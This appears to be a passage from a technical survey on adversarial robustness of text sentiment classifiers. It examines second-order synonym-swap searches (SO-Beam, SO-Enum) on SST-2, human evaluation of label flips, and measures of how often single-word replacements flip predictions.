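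SO-Beam is faster than SO-Enum, even though it can search three times as far from the original sentence, because it stops at the first flip. Its successful searches changed only 1.1 to 1.8 words on average, depending on the classifier, so few of them can have used all six rounds. When flips are harder to find, more searches run to the end and the average running time rises. SO-Beam took almost three times as long on the robustly trained LSTM, where it failed most often, as on the ordinary one.

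### Comparison with random replacement

A high success rate might come from the neighborhood rather than the search. If most of the generated sentences were vulnerable, any method of picking them would do well. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues describe this problem more generally. New attacks often change both the search method and the permitted edits, so a higher success rate could be due to either. Separating the two requires comparing search methods under the same permitted edits.

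Zhang and colleagues compared SO-Beam with a baseline that replaces up to six words at random, using the same language model and cutoff. On the robustly trained classifiers, the baseline succeeded on 18.8% of the test sentences for the bag of words, 22.3% for the convolutional network, 15.2% for the LSTM and 25.1% for the Transformer. SO-Beam succeeded on at least 77.5% for each classifier. They conclude that minimizing the loss is effective.

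Yoo and colleagues also treat the search budget, the amount of computation an attack may use, as a separate factor. The 2021 paper doesn't give the number of random sentences its baseline tried for each test sentence, so the comparison doesn't show how much the guided search helps. If the baseline tried one, then about one random neighbor in five is vulnerable, and a few dozen tries might come close to SO-Beam's rate. If it tried thousands, the guided search accounts for most of SO-Beam's success.

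The loss can't explain all of SO-Beam's advantage over random replacement. SO-Beam checks every one-word neighbor in the first round, and it uses the loss only if none of them flips. On the robustly trained convolutional network, successful searches changed 1.3 words on average, so most of them probably ended in that round. Much of the advantage may therefore come from checking hundreds of close neighbors. A random baseline with the same number of checks as SO-Beam would show how much the loss adds.

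### What can go wrong in the search

The generator can edit the word that the swap is supposed to replace, because the published pseudocode hides every position in turn, including that one. If "book" replaces "film", the swap from "film" to "movie" has nothing to act on, and the two scores are identical. This can't produce a false flip, but it can waste search effort. A sentence that scores 0.5 both times has a loss of 1.39, so it ranks ahead of a usable sentence with scores of 0.95 and 0.93. If such sentences fill the beam, the search may fail for that reason alone. The generator can also insert a second "film" elsewhere in the sentence. Counting the word in each candidate detects both errors. A program can avoid them by never editing the original "film" and rejecting any neighbor that contains the word twice.

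In their separate tests for gender bias, Zhang and colleagues address a related problem with a blacklist that stops the generator from inserting gendered words. If it inserted one, changing "he" to "she" could make the pronoun refer to someone else in the sentence. They describe no such blacklist for synonym swaps.

Some neighbors are ungrammatical. The cutoff compares each proposal only with the best proposal for the same gap, so it lets poor proposals through when all of them are poor. The model also has to fit later replacements around any earlier mistakes. One search changed "good old-fashioned slash-and-hack is back!" to "a old-fashioned slash-and-hack is back!", and another made a long sentence unreadable by replacing "to" with "cannot". Both counted as successes against the robustly trained convolutional network. The median perplexity can look normal even when a minority of the sentences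 are broken, so someone has to read a sample.

A less visible bias affects which words the generator favors. In *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) studied the last part of BERT, which turns its internal numbers into word probabilities. They found that one set of learned constants there raises the probability of common words and lowers that of rare ones. When they removed these constants from the smaller of two BERT models, a standard measure of the divergence between its predictions and the word frequencies in its training text rose from 0.20 to 0.39, where zero is a perfect match.

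They did not test DistilBERT, but it probably has the same preference. BERT's training text was Wikipedia and a collection of books, whereas film reviewers like unusual words, such as "scintillating" and "high-spirited" in the SST-2 sentences. The neighborhood therefore probably contains too many plain sentences and misses some that a critic might write. Comparing word frequencies in the generated sentences and real reviews would show the bias. Further training on reviews might reduce it. When Kobayashi and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model further on abstracts of machine learning papers, the rank correlation between its constants and the word frequencies in the abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62.

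The most serious mistake, as in first-order tests, is to treat a failed search as proof that no flip exists. SO-Beam discards almost all of the six-word neighborhood and tries one swap. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) compared heuristic searches with exhaustive ones in first-order tests in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*. They count 2,951 versions of the sentence "you 've seen them a million times" with up to three typing errors, each replacing a letter with one nearby on the keyboard, which is few enough to check them all. In adversarially trained networks, such checks exposed weaknesses that heuristic attacks can miss.

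A small search can also distort comparisons between classifiers. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports beam searches against a model that ranks documents for a search query, with and without adversarial training. The smaller search kept 8 candidates with 8 variants each for up to 128 steps, and the larger kept 16 with 16 variants each for up to 512 steps. Adversarial training appeared to help much more against the smaller search. SO-Beam could similarly overstate the benefit of robust training if that training only moved the vulnerable sentences a few more words away. Rerunning SO-Beam on the sentences where it failed, with a larger beam, more rounds and a second or third swap, would test for this.

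*Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) recommends publishing the search procedure along with any failed attacks, because the failures are evidence only about what that procedure could have found. For a second-order test, this means reporting the language model, the two limits on replacements, the number of rounds, the beam width and the rule for choosing the swap. The 2021 paper gives all of these, but it doesn't specify whether the program protects the swapped word, what happens to test sentences with no eligible swap, or how the generator handles words that the language model splits into several pieces. Zhang and colleagues released their code, and anyone comparing new success rates with theirs should first check these points there.

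## What the search found in ordinary and robustly trained classifiers

SO-Beam found a vulnerable sentence near at least 98% of the test sentences for every classifier with ordinary training. Robust training lowered that rate only slightly for the convolutional network (96.0%) and the Transformer (96.2%), and more for the bag-of-words model (88.4%) and the LSTM (77.5%).

### The nine classifiers

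Zhang and colleagues trained five ordinary classifiers on SST-2. The bag of words, the convolutional network and the LSTM all start from GloVe vectors and have one hidden layer of 100 units. The fourth is a small Transformer with three layers. The fifth, BERT-base, is a much larger Transformer that was pretrained on general text before being trained on film reviews. It labeled 92.7% of the test sentences correctly, while the other four scored between 81.4% and 82.5%.

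They then trained robust versions of the four smaller designs, three with Jia and colleagues' method and the Transformer with a related one that protects against up to six substitutions per sentence. The training used the same synonym list as the second-order search, so the search tried only word pairs that the training had covered. BERT-base has no robust version because no effective method existed for training one.

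The 2021 paper doesn't report the accuracy of the robust versions. This omission matters because a classifier that labeled every sentence positive would have no vulnerable sentences.

### Success rates

The Genetic attack ran on 100 test sentences and the other three methods on all 872. SO-Enum changed at most two words, and SO-Beam at most six.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Genetic | BAE | SO-Enum | SO-Beam |
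|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary training** | | | | | |
| Bag of words | 81.4% | 57.0% | 69.7% | 95.3% | 99.7% |
| Convolutional | 82.5% | 62.0% | 71.0% | 95.3% | 99.8% |
| LSTM | 81.7% | 60.0% | 68.3% | 95.8% | 99.5% |
| Transformer | 82.1% | 73.0% | 74.3% | 95.4% | 98.0% |
| BERT-base | 92.7% | 41.0% | 61.5% | 94.3% | 98.7% |
| **Robust training** | | | | | |
| Bag of words | not given | 28.0% | 63.1% | 81.5% | 88.4% |
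| Convolutional | not given | 23.0% | 64.4% | 91.0% | 96.0% |
| LSTM | not given | 24.0% | 61.0% | 62.9% | 77.5% |
| Transformer | not given | 56.0% | 71.6% | 91.2% | 96.2% |

The only success rates in the paper's abstract, 96.0% to 99.8%, are for SO-Beam on convolutional networks and Transformers. They exclude the two robust classifiers on which the search did worst.

Genetic and BAE have to flip the label of one particular sentence, while SO-Beam succeeds if the swap flips any of the hundreds or thousands of sentences it checks. Comparing their success rates across a row therefore doesn't show which attack is stronger. Zhang and colleagues included the first-order attacks only for reference, because they had no earlier second-order method to compare with. The rates may also cover different sentences, since TextAttack normally skips those that the classifier already mislabels, whereas a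 second-order search can use them.

Comparing classifiers under the same attack, down a column, is safer. Robust training cut the Genetic attack's success rate from 62% to 23% for the convolutional network, and by similar amounts for the bag of words and the LSTM. It lowered BAE's rates by only 3 to 7 percentage points, probably because BAE can use words outside the synonym list. The Genetic rates come from only 100 sentences, so the 95% confidence interval around 23% runs from about 16% to 32%. The differences between 23%, 24% and 28% are therefore too small to show which of the three robust classifiers resists that attack best.

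The second-order rates for ordinary classifiers are so close to 100% that the failures are easier to compare. These are the approximate numbers of test sentences, out of 872, for which SO-Beam found no vulnerable sentence:

| Design | Ordinary training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 3 | 101 |
| Convolutional | 2 | 35 |
| LSTM | 4 | 196 |
| Transformer | 17 | 33 |

Robust training therefore had some effect beyond the test sentences, and a considerable one for the LSTM. Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that these classifiers are not second-order robust still holds, because a single vulnerable sentence is enough to fail their definition. Even the robustly trained LSTM had a vulnerable sentence near 676 of the 872 test sentences.

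Better accuracy made little difference to SO-Beam's success rate. BERT-base made less than half as many errors as the other ordinary classifiers, and both first-order attacks succeeded least often against it, yet SO-Beam succeeded on 98.7% of its test sentences. A success rate this close to 100% can't separate good classifiers from mediocre ones, because BERT-base might have far fewer vulnerable sentences than the bag of words and still have at least one near almost every test sentence.

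A simple calculation shows how few it takes. Suppose that a test sentence has 300 neighbors and that each has a 1% chance of being vulnerable, independently of the others. The chance of at least one vulnerable neighbor is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

A complete search would then succeed on about 95% of test sentences, even though the swap leaves the label unchanged in 99% of the neighbors. Real neighbors resemble each other, so their chances of being vulnerable aren't independent, but the success rate alone doesn't show whether roughly 1% of neighbors are vulnerable or half of them are.

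### How much the search changed

Successful searches usually changed one or two words. This table shows median perplexities for the test sentences and for the vulnerable sentences found near them.

| Classifier | SO-Enum: words | SO-Enum: perplexity | SO-Beam: words | SO-Beam: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary training** | | | | |
| Bag of words | 1.1 | 168 → 202 | 1.2 | 166 → 202 |
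| Convolutional | 1.1 | 170 → 204 | 1.2 | 166 → 201 |
| LSTM | 1.1 | 168 → 204 | 1.2 | 166 → 204 |
| Transformer | 1.0 | 165 → 193 | 1.1 | 165 → 195 |
| BERT-base | 1.3 | 170 → 229 | 1.4 | 168 → 222 |
| **Robust training** | | | | |
| Bag of words | 1.2 | 170 → 212 | 1.4 | 171 → 222 |
| Convolutional | 1.2 | 166 → 209 | 1.3 | 168 → 210 |
| LSTM | 1.3 | 194 → 251 | 1.8 | 185 → 260 |
| Transformer | 1.2 | 170 → 213 | 1.3 | 165 → 208 |

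For the robust convolutional network and Transformer, SO-Beam changed 1.3 words on average, and median perplexity rose from about 165 to about 210. An average of 1.3 means that roughly 70% or more of the successful searches changed exactly one word, if all of them changed at least one. Some may have changed none, because the neighborhood usually includes the test sentence itself.

The search sometimes changes only a minor word. The robust convolutional network rated the test sentence "the cold turkey would've been a far better title" 73% negative, and 56% negative when "colder" replaced "cold". After the search changed "would" to "might", the same swap flipped the label from 61% negative to 62% positive. Other edits change what the review says. "A tender, heartfelt family drama" became "a somber, heartfelt funeral drama", and replacing "heartfelt" with "deepest" then flipped the network's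 label from 60% positive to 61% negative.

Both the word count and the perplexity describe the vulnerable sentence before the swap, so a reported distance of 1.3 words from the test sentence becomes about 2.3 once the swap flips the label. The median perplexity includes "The cold turkey might've been a far better title" but not the version with "the colder turkey", which spoils the idiom. The modest rise in perplexity is therefore evidence that the search finds fairly natural sentences, but not that they remain natural after the swap.

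First-order attacks on the robust convolutional network appear to damage sentences more than the second-order search does. Successful Genetic attacks changed 2.7 words and raised the median perplexity from 136 to 236, and successful BAE attacks changed 1.5 words and raised it from 211 to 279. But each method succeeded on a different set of sentences, and the first-order figures do include the substitutions that flip the label. Zhang and colleagues add that the Genetic attack would need to change only one word if it started from one of their vulnerable sentences, but this is true by definition and so isn't further evidence of weakness.

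### Why the robustly trained LSTM did better

The gap between the robust LSTM (77.5%) and the robust convolutional network (96.0%) is too large to be explained by the choice of test sentences. With 872 sentences, the margin of error is about three points for the LSTM and one for the convolutional network. The Genetic attack did not show this difference, as its success rates on the two models were 24% and 23%.

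The LSTM's vulnerable sentences tend to be further from the original sentences. Raising the limit from two changed words to six added 14.6 points to the success rate on the LSTM, compared with 5 to 7 points on the other robust classifiers. SO-Enum had already checked every sentence that the generator could produce in two rounds, so SO-Beam must have needed at least three rounds to find the additional successes, which make up almost a fifth of its total on the LSTM. More rounds would probably find more, so the 77.5% success rate partly depends on when the search stopped.

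Sentences whose label flips when one word is swapped seem to be rarer for the LSTM. The random baseline succeeded least often on the LSTM, followed by the bag of words, the convolutional network and the Transformer, the same order as for SO-Enum and SO-Beam. Neither the baseline nor SO-Enum uses the loss, so poor guidance from the loss can't be the only reason for SO-Beam's lower rate on the LSTM.

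The reason they are rarer is less clear. In terms of the linear example, the strip may be narrower because the swaps move the LSTM's score less. An LSTM reads a sentence one word at a time and carries a running summary forward, so robust training has to limit the effect of a substitution through every later step. This might make the network less sensitive to all words, including the ones that should matter. If so, the robust LSTM's labels would be harder to flip partly because it is a worse classifier. Its accuracy and the scores from its searches would help settle this, but the paper reports neither.

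The choice of swap might matter too, because scoring two words on their own may be a poor guide to their effect in an LSTM. Trying several swaps per sentence would show whether the search was picking the wrong ones. The paper also reports only one network for each combination of design and training, so some of the difference could come from the random starting point of that LSTM.

When nearly every search succeeded, the test sentences had a median perplexity of about 166. For the robust LSTM, the sentences with successful searches had a median of 185, so the searches must have failed more often on sentences with lower perplexity. These may be the longer sentences, where GPT-2 has more context for its predictions and a single edit changes a smaller share of the input. Success rates by sentence length would test this and would be easy to compute with the published code.

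### Replications and later uses

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the robustness experiment or repeated it on a classifier newer than BERT-base. The abstract of Chong Zhang's UCLA thesis on the same framework, *On the Robustness of Robustness and Counterfactual Bias Evaluation*, gives the same range of 96.0% to 99.8% and names no additional classifiers. The published test therefore covers small English sentiment classifiers of 2021, on one dataset of short film reviews. It is unknown whether a much larger model would do better, and the BERT-base result is only weak evidence that it wouldn't.

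A later paper, *Counter-GAP* (Xie, Kocijan and colleagues, 2023), cites the work for its other half, on bias. It tests programs that work out which person a pronoun refers to. Xie and colleagues took passages from fiction, exchanged the characters' names and genders, and checked whether the program was still right. As a control, which the second-order robustness test lacks, they also exchanged names within a gender. Neither change should have any effect, but for a program based on BERT-base, exchanging genders changed whether the answer was correct in 20.8% of comparisons, and exchanging names within a gender did so in 16.0%. Xie and colleagues attribute only the difference, 4.8 points, to gender. A similar control for synonym swaps would measure how often a plainly irrelevant edit, such as a new surname for the director, flips the same sentences.

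*The Tail Wagging the Dog* (2022) also tested whether a bias evaluation holds up under small changes to its test sentences. On the original sentences of one benchmark, the model SpanBERT appeared less biased than a small version of the model UnifiedQA. Adding a clause or an adjective to the sentences reversed the order. The 2021 robustness results show a smaller change in ranking. Among the four robust classifiers, the convolutional network had the lowest success rate under the Genetic attack but the second highest under SO-Beam.

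*Single Word Change is All You Need* (2024) is the later work most similar to the robustness test. It measures each word's ability to flip a classifier's predictions when it replaces another word. It tests these replacements on sentences from a dataset and doesn't search for new sentences.

Studies of language models used as classifiers have also tested robustness only around given sentences. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) describes a word substitution attack on the open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using sentences from SST-2 and other datasets. *CluCERT* (2025) computes certificates for Vicuna, another open model, using 2,000 examples per dataset and 1,000 altered versions of each example. In a much smaller test of synonyms for feelings, *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) found that GPT-4o failed two of seven cases and Gemini 2.0 Flash failed three of eight.

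Repeating the 2021 experiment on a language model would take some adaptation, because many commercial models return only text. Both searches use the classifier's probabilities to choose the swap, and SO-Beam also uses them to rank sentences. The attack in *Confidence Elicitation* works without these probabilities by asking the model how confident it is and using the answers as a rough score. SO-Beam could use such a score in its loss, although it might be too rough to show the small differences that guide the search before any label flips. SO-Enum can detect a flip from the labels alone, but it would still need scores to choose the swap and would have to query the model for every neighbor.

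## Deciding whether a flip is an error

A flip is an error only if the two sentences should have the same label, in which case exactly one of the two predictions is wrong. If the swap turns praise into criticism, both predictions may be right. When Zhang and colleagues asked people to rate a sample of the flips they had found, the sentiment clearly stayed the same in 71% of the pairs.

### The human evaluation

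The researchers randomly chose 100 successful SO-Beam searches. Each search supplied four texts: the test sentence and the vulnerable sentence, both before and after the swap. Three US workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, rated each text, and the researchers took the median. Workers earned three cents per rating, which was expected to take about ten seconds.

To measure naturalness, the workers rated from 1 to 5 how likely each text was to be an original sentence rather than one altered by a computer. The test sentences averaged 3.87 and the vulnerable sentences 3.63. This supports the claim that the search finds fairly natural sentences, although the scale may not be very sensitive. Even the real test sentences averaged below 4, the score for "likely an original example", perhaps because SST-2 sentences are in lower case with stray spaces. The paper doesn't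 say whether the averages include the versions after the swap, such as "an engage look".

The workers also rated sentiment from 1 to 5, and the researchers grouped the ratings into negative, neutral and positive. They counted sentiment as preserved only if both versions were positive or both were negative. By this rule, the swap preserved sentiment in 85% of the test sentences and 71% of the vulnerable ones.

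### Why 71% is not a correction factor

SO-Beam succeeded on 96.0% of test sentences for the robustly trained convolutional network. Multiplying that by 71% gives 68%, but this isn't an estimate of how many test sentences have a genuine error nearby, mainly because of how the rule treats neutral ratings.

| Human ratings of the two versions | Counted as preserved? | What the flip means |
|---|---|---|
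| Both positive or both negative | yes | one prediction is wrong |
| One positive, one negative | no | both predictions may be right |
| Both neutral | no | neither label is correct |
| One neutral, one not | no | unclear |

The paper doesn't break down the remaining 29%, which covers the last three rows. The swap could have reversed the sentiment in anywhere from 0 to 29 of the 100 pairs, depending on how many of the 29 included a neutral rating. Neutral ratings are probably common, because so many vulnerable sentences mix praise and criticism. Neutral ratings could also explain much of the drop from 85% to 71%, since the test sentence and the vulnerable sentence undergo the same swap.

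The search also stops at the first flip. If that flip is invalid, the same neighborhood may still contain a valid one, so multiplying would wrongly remove the test sentence from the count.

Finally, the sample is small, and the paper doesn't report which classifiers it came from. With 100 pairs, the 95% confidence interval around 71% runs from about 61% to 79%, and doesn't account for differences between classifiers.

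### Four published flips

These examples, from the LSTM with ordinary training, show why synonym quality and sentence clarity have to be judged separately.

| Swap | Vulnerable sentence (part) | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| scintillating → mesmerizing | "scintillating performances" that "keep the plot predictable" | 91% negative | 90% positive |
| career → quarry | "a major career as a commercial yet amateur filmmaker" | 76% positive | 75% negative |
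| young → juvenile | "a moderately serious look at young women" | 94% positive | 81% negative |
| sometimes → occasionally | "a sometimes disturbing film" | 62% negative | 55% positive |

The first example is the strongest evidence against the classifier. "Scintillating" and "mesmerizing" are close synonyms, and both predictions have high confidence. The sentence praises the actors and complains about the plot, so readers might disagree about its overall sentiment, but swapping the adjective would hardly change their minds.

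"Quarry" has the wrong sense. French uses *carrière* for both a career and a stone quarry, which may be how the two became synonyms, since one of the databases used to make the word vectors was built from translations. The swapped sentence makes no sense, so it is hard to say which label the classifier should have given it.

"Juvenile" can mean "young", but in a film review it often means "childish", so the swap changes the tone but probably not the label. "A moderately serious look at juvenile women" is an odd phrase but isn't clearly a criticism. If annotators gave both versions the same label, the flip would count as an error even though the words are poor synonyms.

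The last example has the opposite problem. "Sometimes" and "occasionally" are good synonyms, but "disturbing" can be praise or criticism, depending on the film. The classifier's probability of a positive label rises from 0.38 to 0.55, and both values are reasonable for such a sentence.

### When the similarity model is wrong

When a first-order attack relies on a similarity model, it may succeed because the similarity model is wrong rather than the classifier, as in Morris's example of the two men sitting down. Researchers had been counting every success as a classifier error.

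He proposed a way to measure how easily a similarity model can be fooled. An attack accepts an altered text if its similarity to the original is at least some threshold ε. For each value of ε, Morris ran two attacks:

- The first replaces words with synonyms and tries to change the classifier's label while keeping the similarity at or above ε.
- The second replaces at least three words with antonyms and succeeds if the similarity is still at or above ε. It targets only the similarity model, which ought to reject these texts.

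The constraint robustness curve plots the first attack's success rate against the second's as the threshold ε varies. With a good similarity model, the first attack often succeeds at some thresholds where the second rarely does, so the curve rises steeply. The summary score is the area under the curve divided by the product of the two attacks' highest success rates. For example, an area of 0.105 and highest rates of 0.7 and 0.3 give a score of 0.105 / (0.7 × 0.3) = 0.5. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

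Morris compared two similarity models. The Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) turns each text into a single vector and compares the vectors. BERTScore compares the texts word by word, using BERT's context-dependent vectors. Morris considered neither model especially good, but USE scored higher for all nine classifiers he tested, although by only 0.001 for one. On SST-2, USE scored between 0.42 and 0.51, and BERTScore between 0.29 and 0.41.

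At any threshold, the attack on the classifier succeeded more than twice as often as the attack on the similarity model. Morris took this as a sign that most published adversarial examples may be genuine classifier errors. The inference is rather weak because the attack on the similarity model uses only antonyms, and a model that rejects most antonyms might still accept many synonyms that have the wrong sense in context.

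*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) examined 26,600 word replacements made by PWWS, an attack that takes synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet. Only 20.2% matched the original word's sense in the sentence, while 75.4% matched a different sense of that word, as when "urge" replaces "recommend" in "I highly recommend it". A program assigned the senses, so these shares are approximate. Similarity scores from the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) were nearly the same for replacements with the right sense, those with the wrong sense, and antonyms.

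### Labeling both sentences directly

The second-order test doesn't need a similarity model, because people can label the vulnerable sentence directly, both before and after the swap.

Morris's objection still applies to the synonym list, because the list is itself an automatic judgment about meaning. It comes from counter-fitted word vectors. Chiang and Lee measured how well distances between these vectors separate right-sense synonyms from other words, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The vectors scored 0.98 for separating them from antonyms, but only 0.63 for synonyms with the wrong sense and 0.43, worse than chance, for other forms of the same word. The doubtful swaps in the 2021 paper fit this pattern. Changing "career" to "quarry" gives a synonym with the wrong sense, while changing "engaging" to "engage" or "cold" to "colder" gives another form of the same word.

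Swapping only one word at least keeps errors in meaning from accumulating. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers rate individual substitutions from four attacks. For TextFooler, the best rated of the four, 24% of the substitutions shown in context scored above "somewhat agree" on whether they preserved the meaning. At that rate, one swap would have a 24% chance of being acceptable. If an attack makes three swaps and they are independent, the chance that all three are acceptable would be 0.24³, or about 1.4%. Using the actual numbers of words changed, Hauser and colleagues estimated that only about 4% of TextFooler's successes were valid.

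But that figure is about meaning, and a flip is an error whenever the *label* should have stayed the same. Other studies of TextFooler show that this distinction makes a large difference. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy surveyed 378 people, who gave 85.9% of its altered reviews the sentiment recorded in the dataset, compared with 88.8% of unedited reviews. The gap was not statistically significant. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, reports an average similarity of 0.91 out of 1 from judges who compared whole movie review sentences. Hauser and colleagues, who had highlighted the changed word, argue that people who compare two long texts tend to overlook small changes.

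The survey also suggests that the synonym list is a better source of swaps than a masked language model. People gave the expected label to 84.2% of the texts from a fast version of the Genetic attack, but to only 55.4% of those from BAE, which is close to guessing. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports an even worse result for an attack that replaces words using a masked language model and sometimes removes them. Human judges found that 7% of its altered texts kept their meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. These results don't count against the second-order search, because it uses a masked language model only to generate neighbors.

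### Confidence at the flip

A flip from 91% negative to 90% positive is more serious than one from 52% negative to 52% positive, even if the sentiment is equally clear. Jia and colleagues examined this in first-order attacks on convolutional networks, using reviews that each network had labeled correctly before the attack. With ordinary training, the network had been more than 70% confident in its original label for 92% of the reviews that the attack flipped. Adding randomly altered reviews to the training data lowered this share only to 87%, while robust training lowered it to 14%.

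Most of the robust network's errors were on reviews it had been unsure about. The difference may be partly because it was less confident in general. It was also less accurate on unaltered reviews (81%, compared with 89%) and didn't fit even its training data very well. The paper doesn't report what share of all its predictions had confidence above 70%, which one would need to know to separate these effects.

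The flips that Zhang and colleagues print show a similar contrast. In 9 of the 14 examples from the ordinary LSTM, both predictions have at least 70% confidence. In the 14 examples from the robustly trained convolutional network, the highest confidence of any prediction is 66%. The two networks differ in design as well as training, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain how they chose the examples. Still, marginal flips may account for most of the convolutional network's 96.0% success rate, and these would matter much less to a user who ignores uncertain predictions.

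In a second-order test, nobody knows in advance which of the two predictions is wrong, so the natural measure of a flip is the lower of the two confidences. The flip for "scintillating" scores 90%, and the flip for "sometimes" scores 55%.

### A protocol for checking flips

The following procedure would address most of these problems at little extra cost:

1. For each classifier, draw a random sample of successful searches. Keep the test sentence and the vulnerable sentence, both before and after the swap.
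2. Have several people label each text as positive, negative, neutral or nonsense. Show the texts one at a time in random order, and never show anyone two versions of the same sentence. Hide the classifier's predictions.
3. Set aside any pair in which either version is neutral or nonsense, and report how many there were.
4. Among the remaining pairs, report how often the two human labels agree, grouped by the lower of the classifier's two confidences.
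5. Report the same figure for the unedited test sentences, as a control.

Dropping neutral pairs fits the task, because SST-2 has no neutral sentences and the classifier can't output "neutral". La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021) make a similar distinction in *The King is Naked*. Their ideal judge of film reviews labels any text that expresses an opinion of a film and rejects everything else, such as a risotto recipe. The dropped pairs are still worth counting, because a classifier that confidently gives opposite labels to two equivalent neutral sentences has a problem, even if neither label can be called wrong.

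The control is needed because people are inconsistent too. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants disagreed with the dataset's label for about 11% of unedited reviews. If each of three annotators errs independently at that rate, their majority label is right about 96.5% of the time. Two groups of three labeling identical texts would then agree on about 93% of them. In the 2021 evaluation, sentiment was "not preserved" in 15% of test sentences. On this rough estimate, nearly half of those could be noise. Showing some unaltered sentences to two separate groups would measure the noise directly.

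The corrected success rate is the share of test sentences with at least one flip that annotators confirm as an error. To measure it, the search has to collect several flips per test sentence instead of stopping at the first. Checking more flips raises the chance of confirming one by mistake, so a second group of annotators should relabel the confirmed pairs.

Deciding which flips are errors could mean labeling thousands of pairs, and language models could do some of the labeling. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, used two language models to check edited texts, without indicating which version was edited. On restaurant reviews with human labels, the better model agreed with the majority of annotators 92% of the time about whether the sentiment had changed, about as often as a single annotator did. The other model agreed with the majority 77% to 84% of the time.

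Klein also tested the models on synonym swaps that should have changed nothing. The models judged that the label stayed the same in 88% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. They disagreed far more about fluency, and the stricter judges accepted only 44% to 72% of the swaps overall. Language models are therefore more dependable when asked about the label than about the general quality of a synonym. However, these swaps involved neutral words. The second-order search picks the words that the classifier scores most differently, and those are probably harder to judge.

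The judge should also be a different model from the one under test, or it may repeat the same mistakes. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) separates the roles similarly, using GPT-4o to write edits and Qwen3-32B to check that they preserve the meaning. In a second-order test, people could label a random sample of the same pairs to show how far the judge's labels can be trusted on this kind of sentence.

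## Measuring how often and how far a swap moves predictions

Researchers measure how common vulnerable sentences are by counting how often a replacement flips the label or averaging how far it moves the score. The success rate of a second-order search doesn't show how common they are.

### How often one word flips predictions

*Single Word Change is All You Need* fixes only the incoming word, w. It takes each sentence that a classifier labels correctly and replaces each word in turn with w. The single-word flip capability κ(w) is the share of these sentences whose label changes for at least one replacement. The robustness score ρ is the share of sentence–word pairs, across the whole vocabulary, for which no replacement changes the label.

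Take n sentences and m words, and let Aᵢⱼ be 1 if word j flips sentence i and 0 if it doesn't. Then κ(wⱼ) = (1/n) Σᵢ Aᵢⱼ, and two lines show that ρ is one minus the average of κ:

ρ = (1/nm) Σᵢⱼ (1 − Aᵢⱼ) = 1 − (1/m) Σⱼ [(1/n) Σᵢ Aᵢⱼ]

 = 1 − (1/m) Σⱼ κ(wⱼ).

The linear classifier from the earlier example can supply a small matrix. Its weights are +0.9 for "deep", −0.7 for "overlong", +0.1 for "film", −0.3 for "movie" and zero for the other words here. Suppose that it labels these three sentences correctly:

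| Sentence (score) | overlong | movie | deep | film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a deep film (1.0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a deep and overlong film (0.3) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| an overlong movie (−1.0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **κ** | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

For example, replacing "deep" with "film" changes the prediction for the second sentence from 0.3 to −0.5. Six of the twelve pairs are flips, so ρ is 0.5, and the average of the four κ values is also 0.5.

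The "movie" column shows how κ differs from a test of one particular swap. Replacing "film" with "movie" in the first sentence leaves a score of 0.6, so the label doesn't flip. "Movie" still gets a 1 because replacing "deep" with it does flip the label, even though the result is "a movie film". κ doesn't check grammar or meaning. Replacing "deep" with "overlong" turns praise into a complaint, so the label ought to change.

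A useful sentiment classifier must therefore have a high κ for words such as "terrible". Both κ and ρ measure sensitivity, only part of which is error.

### The exact measurement on BERT

The same paper reports κ for BERT-base, computed exactly on two datasets, AG (news articles on four topics) and MR (positive and negative film reviews). BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries and the average MR review has 32 words, so an average review has nearly a million single-word variants. The calculation covered about 1,000 sentences per dataset.

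| | AG (news) | MR (film reviews) |
|---|---|---|
| Time on one V100 graphics card | 197 hours | 115 hours |
| Sentences flipped by 95% of words | at least 6.5% | at least 12.4% |
| Sentences flipped by the top 0.1% of words | as many as 38.7% | as many as 49.4% |
| ρ | 90.9% | 83.8% |
| Average κ (from ρ) | 9.1% | 16.2% |

Most words in the vocabulary have nothing to do with films, yet nearly all of them flip at least 12.4% of the reviews, close to the average of 16.2%. The loss of the original word probably explains much of this. If a review has only one word of praise, replacing it with any other word may flip the label, and the review may no longer have a correct label. Repeating the count with a blank in place of the original word would show how many flips come from losing that word.

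The chance that a single random replacement flips a review is also lower than the average κ of 16.2%, because each word is tried at every position and needs to work at only one. If only one position in 32 worked in each flipped review, the chance would be about 0.5%, so the true figure lies somewhere between 0.5% and 16.2%.

SP-Attack, the attack that accompanies these measures, adds the checks on meaning that they lack. It tries the 50 words with the highest κ in every position, then uses similarity and fluency scores to choose among the variants that flip. It succeeded on 93.5% of the MR reviews that BERT-base had labeled correctly, and on 82.7% of the AG articles. Human annotators judged that 93% of the altered reviews and 87% of the altered articles kept their original label. Many of the flips behind a high κ are therefore real classifier errors. For example, swapping in the word "online"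 repeatedly changed the predicted label from business news to technology news.

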